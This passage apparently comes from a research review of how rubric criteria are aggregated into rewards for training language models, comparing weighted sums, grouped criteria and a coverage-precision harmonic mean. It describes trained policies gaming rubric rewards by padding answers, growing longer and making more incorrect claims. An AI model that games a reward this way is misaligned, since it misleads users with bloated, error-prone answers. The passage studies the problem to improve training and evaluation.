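Answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For the same prompt, answers that met more of the criteria rewarding content tended to be longer and contain more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly by making more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational and suggest testing reweighting and targeted negative criteria next.

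Each explanation predicts a different result from the experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*:

| Change to the reward | Prediction if missing criteria are the cause | Prediction if summing is the cause | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group the existing criteria | Little improvement | Improvement | 26.0 → 34.9 |
| Add a missing criterion to the sum | Improvement | Little improvement, because other criteria can offset it | 26.0 → 34.2 |

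Both changes helped by similar amounts, so both explanations are probably partly right. That paper presents summing as the main fault, which the second row doesn't support. Its case is also weaker in science, where grouping the original criteria recovered only about 3 of the 11 points lost, while grouping and rewriting them recovered 7.5.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several of these remedies on the same model and medical questions that Mahmoud and colleagues used. Their test combines rubric coverage with GPT-5.4's choice between the trained and untrained models' answers, which it makes without seeing the rubric.

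| Reward | Coverage | Win rate against untrained model | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Heavier weights on things to avoid | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| New criteria added during training | 38.7% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Coverage combined with precision | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

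Neither heavier weights nor extra criteria came close to fixing the problem. A language model chose the weight increases, and they may have been too small. If things to avoid have 8.6% of the total weight, tripling their weights raises their share to only 22%.

The two added criteria required every part of a response to be necessary and every claim to be correct. A 9,000-character answer will almost never meet either one. If no response in a rollout group does, the criteria have no effect on the training signal for that group. This may be why they helped so little here, while the criterion added in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which the untrained model's answers met 46% of the time, helped a good deal.

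Precision, by contrast, varies between responses. Ryu and colleagues have a judge divide the response into sentences and calculate the fraction that are both necessary and correct. With coverage C and precision P, the reward is their harmonic mean:

2PC / (P + C)

Under the harmonic mean, a response with 60% coverage and 20% precision scores 0.30, while one with 40% on both scores 0.40. A plain average gives both 0.40. Yet when Ryu and colleagues trained with the plain average, precision was 55.3%, slightly higher than the 53.2% from the harmonic mean. Coverage was lower, at 26.2% against 32.5%, because the policy could make up for poor coverage with high precision. So a sum can prevent padding if half of the reward depends on a graded measure of it, but the responses may be less complete.

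### The test has weights too

Most studies of weighting schemes test the trained policies with another weighted rubric score, so the test's weights affect which scheme looks best. Suppose the policy trained with one scheme writes X and the policy trained with another writes Z. With equal weights, X would score 29% and Z 57%, but with the two-branch tree, X would score 50% and Z 40%. HealthBench, the most common test in this literature, also favors content over restraint. Mahmoud and colleagues count 76% of its weight as rewarding the presence of something.

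The choice of test weights may matter little when comparing models. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment banking work, recalculated its leaderboard with other weights, including one set that replaced 1, 3, 5 and 10 with their squares. No model moved by more than one place. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and found that neither tree-shaped aggregation nor whitened weights consistently improved rubric evaluation.

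Those results are less reassuring for training experiments. Policies trained from the same model with different weights may differ by only a point or two overall, and mainly in which criteria they trade away for others. Also, the responses scored on a leaderboard were not optimized against its weights, unlike those from the policies in a training experiment.

A stronger second judge doesn't remove the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 steps on unfamiliar prompts, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. The gap between their scores shows where the training judge gave undeserved credit, but both judges use the same rubric and would miss anything it leaves out.

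Strict completion is the share of prompts on which a response meets every required criterion, so other strengths can't compensate for missing one. Z gets no credit for its explanation if it lacks the dose. Someone still has to decide which criteria are required, and completion rates in training studies are often so low that real differences are hard to detect. A padded response can also pass, because strict completion checks only what is in the rubric.

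Held-out criteria can detect such padding only if they check something different from the training rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training used neither of the two HealthBench scores, and appropriateness fell while the other score rose. But the untrained model had earned its high appropriateness score with cautious answers that left out most of what the physicians wanted, so a developer who looked only at that score might choose a policy that says too little.

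Rubric-free comparisons need no explicit weights and can reflect faults that nobody anticipated. They also provide the best evidence that weighted sums don't always make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared answers without a rubric, and both preferred the policies trained on a weighted sum to the untrained model in writing and dialogue. The preference was overwhelming in writing, but GPT-5.6-luna's was narrow in dialogue.

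Judges in such a comparison still have to balance completeness against brevity, and they do so differently. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the policy trained on a weighted sum to the untrained model in 262 of 300 pairs. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in about 90% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference.

The judge's instructions affect the measured win rate as much as the choice of judge does. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. When Ryu and colleagues used these instructions, one of their trained policies beat the untrained model on 20.7% of medical prompts, compared with 88.6% under instructions from another study.
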